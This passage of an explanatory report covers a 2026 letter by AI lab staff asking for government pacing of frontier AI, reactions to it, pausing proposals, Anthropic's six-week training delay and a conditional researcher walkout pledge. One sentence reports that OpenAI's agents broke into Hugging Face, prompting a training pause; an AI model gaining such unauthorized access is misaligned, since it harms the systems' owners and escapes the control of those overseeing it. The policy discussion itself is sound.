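The GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared their managers, or just attention from strangers online. If companies had simply told their staff to sign, presumably fewer would have done so anonymously.

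The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the chief executives, "It is their company. They could just stop." The executives' best defence is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab that stops alone loses its place without preventing anything. Critics also suspect that established companies want rules that would keep newcomers out. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait for American labs. The signatories had partly anticipated this objection by asking for an international effort.

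The letter is probably best understood as a joint statement by staff and managers who wanted the same thing from the government. It shows that concern about the pace of AI was widespread at the labs and respectable enough to express. It is weak evidence that researchers had leverage, because nobody threatened to withhold anything and the two companies with the most signatories didn't have to concede anything.

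### What has followed since July

Some politicians took up the request. On 4 August the American congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, backed the letter and called for mandatory rules on AI. In early September a group of state legislators, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urged all the frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" themselves, immediately and with independent verification, because AI was likely to move faster than government. The labs are not known to have agreed on one.

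*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal by researchers for such a framework, would have AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain work if a model fails. In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and backed only by public pressure. In stronger versions, the developers make a collective agreement, or a single auditor tests all their models. In the strongest, the law requires them to run the tests and pause if a model fails. Only the last version would bind a company that refused to sign up, and only in countries that passed the law.

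Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it would delay training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue during the delay. As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

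There is no good evidence that the July letter caused the delay. Four months separate them, and the signatories had made their request to the government, not to Anthropic. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He had signed the letter himself, and in June his company had asked for a way to pause, so the letter and the delay may both reflect what Anthropic's leaders already believed. Staff might still have influenced those beliefs through many months of private argument, which outsiders can't observe.

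The delay shows that a lab can withstand a small slowdown without waiting for its rivals to slow down too. Altman said OpenAI had also paused some training in July after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a leading lab loses some of its advantage in a six-week delay, and might lose all of it in a six-month one.

### A pledge to stop work together

In May 2026, before the letter, a user of the online forum LessWrong proposed a much more demanding commitment. Under the plan in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, researchers would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a fixed number of months, but only if enough of their peers at the frontier labs did the same. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who had agreed to halt their work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms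 built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

The condition addresses the threshold problem. In the team that stalled at two signatures, nobody wanted to act before the others. Suppose its members instead sign a pledge that takes effect only when seventeen people have signed. Each of the seventeen least cautious members needs no more than sixteen others to join, so all of them can sign without being exposed in a small group, and the third researcher's mortgage no longer matters. Their work is worth $510 million to the lab, just enough to stop the $500 million launch.

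The author would begin by surveying researchers on what they would be willing to do and under what conditions. A website would then collect pledges and publish a running total for each lab, with the labs' names hidden. Many researchers say in surveys that AI might end in disaster, and even if the pledge never took effect, the totals would show how many were prepared to risk their jobs over it. If hardly anyone signed, governments would have less reason to leave the industry to regulate itself.

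Verification is a serious obstacle. The website would have to confirm that each person worked at a frontier lab without letting the employer find out who had signed, and the author had found no risk-free way to check a work email address. Confirming that people had stopped work once the pledge took effect would be just as hard. Someone who had pledged might see sixteen colleagues walk out and decide that a seventeenth was unnecessary, and no court would enforce the pledge.

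Retaliation would hurt foreign researchers most. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but those on an H-1B work visa have only 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. They might have to leave the country, whereas an American colleague with vested shares could afford to take a long break. Researchers in China could face consequences worse than losing a job.

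Some people also doubt that a walkout would slow progress much. One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress might depend more on chips and data than on researchers. Most evidence from 2026 suggests that labs still need their researchers, but they could need them less as AI agents take over more of the work. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now for this reason.

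The hardest obstacle is the labs that don't take part. The author wanted to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The same commenter estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders. If researchers at the leading labs stopped for a year and the others carried on, those other labs would catch up by the fifth month and then lead for at least seven months. A useful halt would therefore need people from xAI. Mowshowitz found xAI to be the one lab conspicuously missing from the letter "Pacing the Frontier", even though signing it required giving up nothing.
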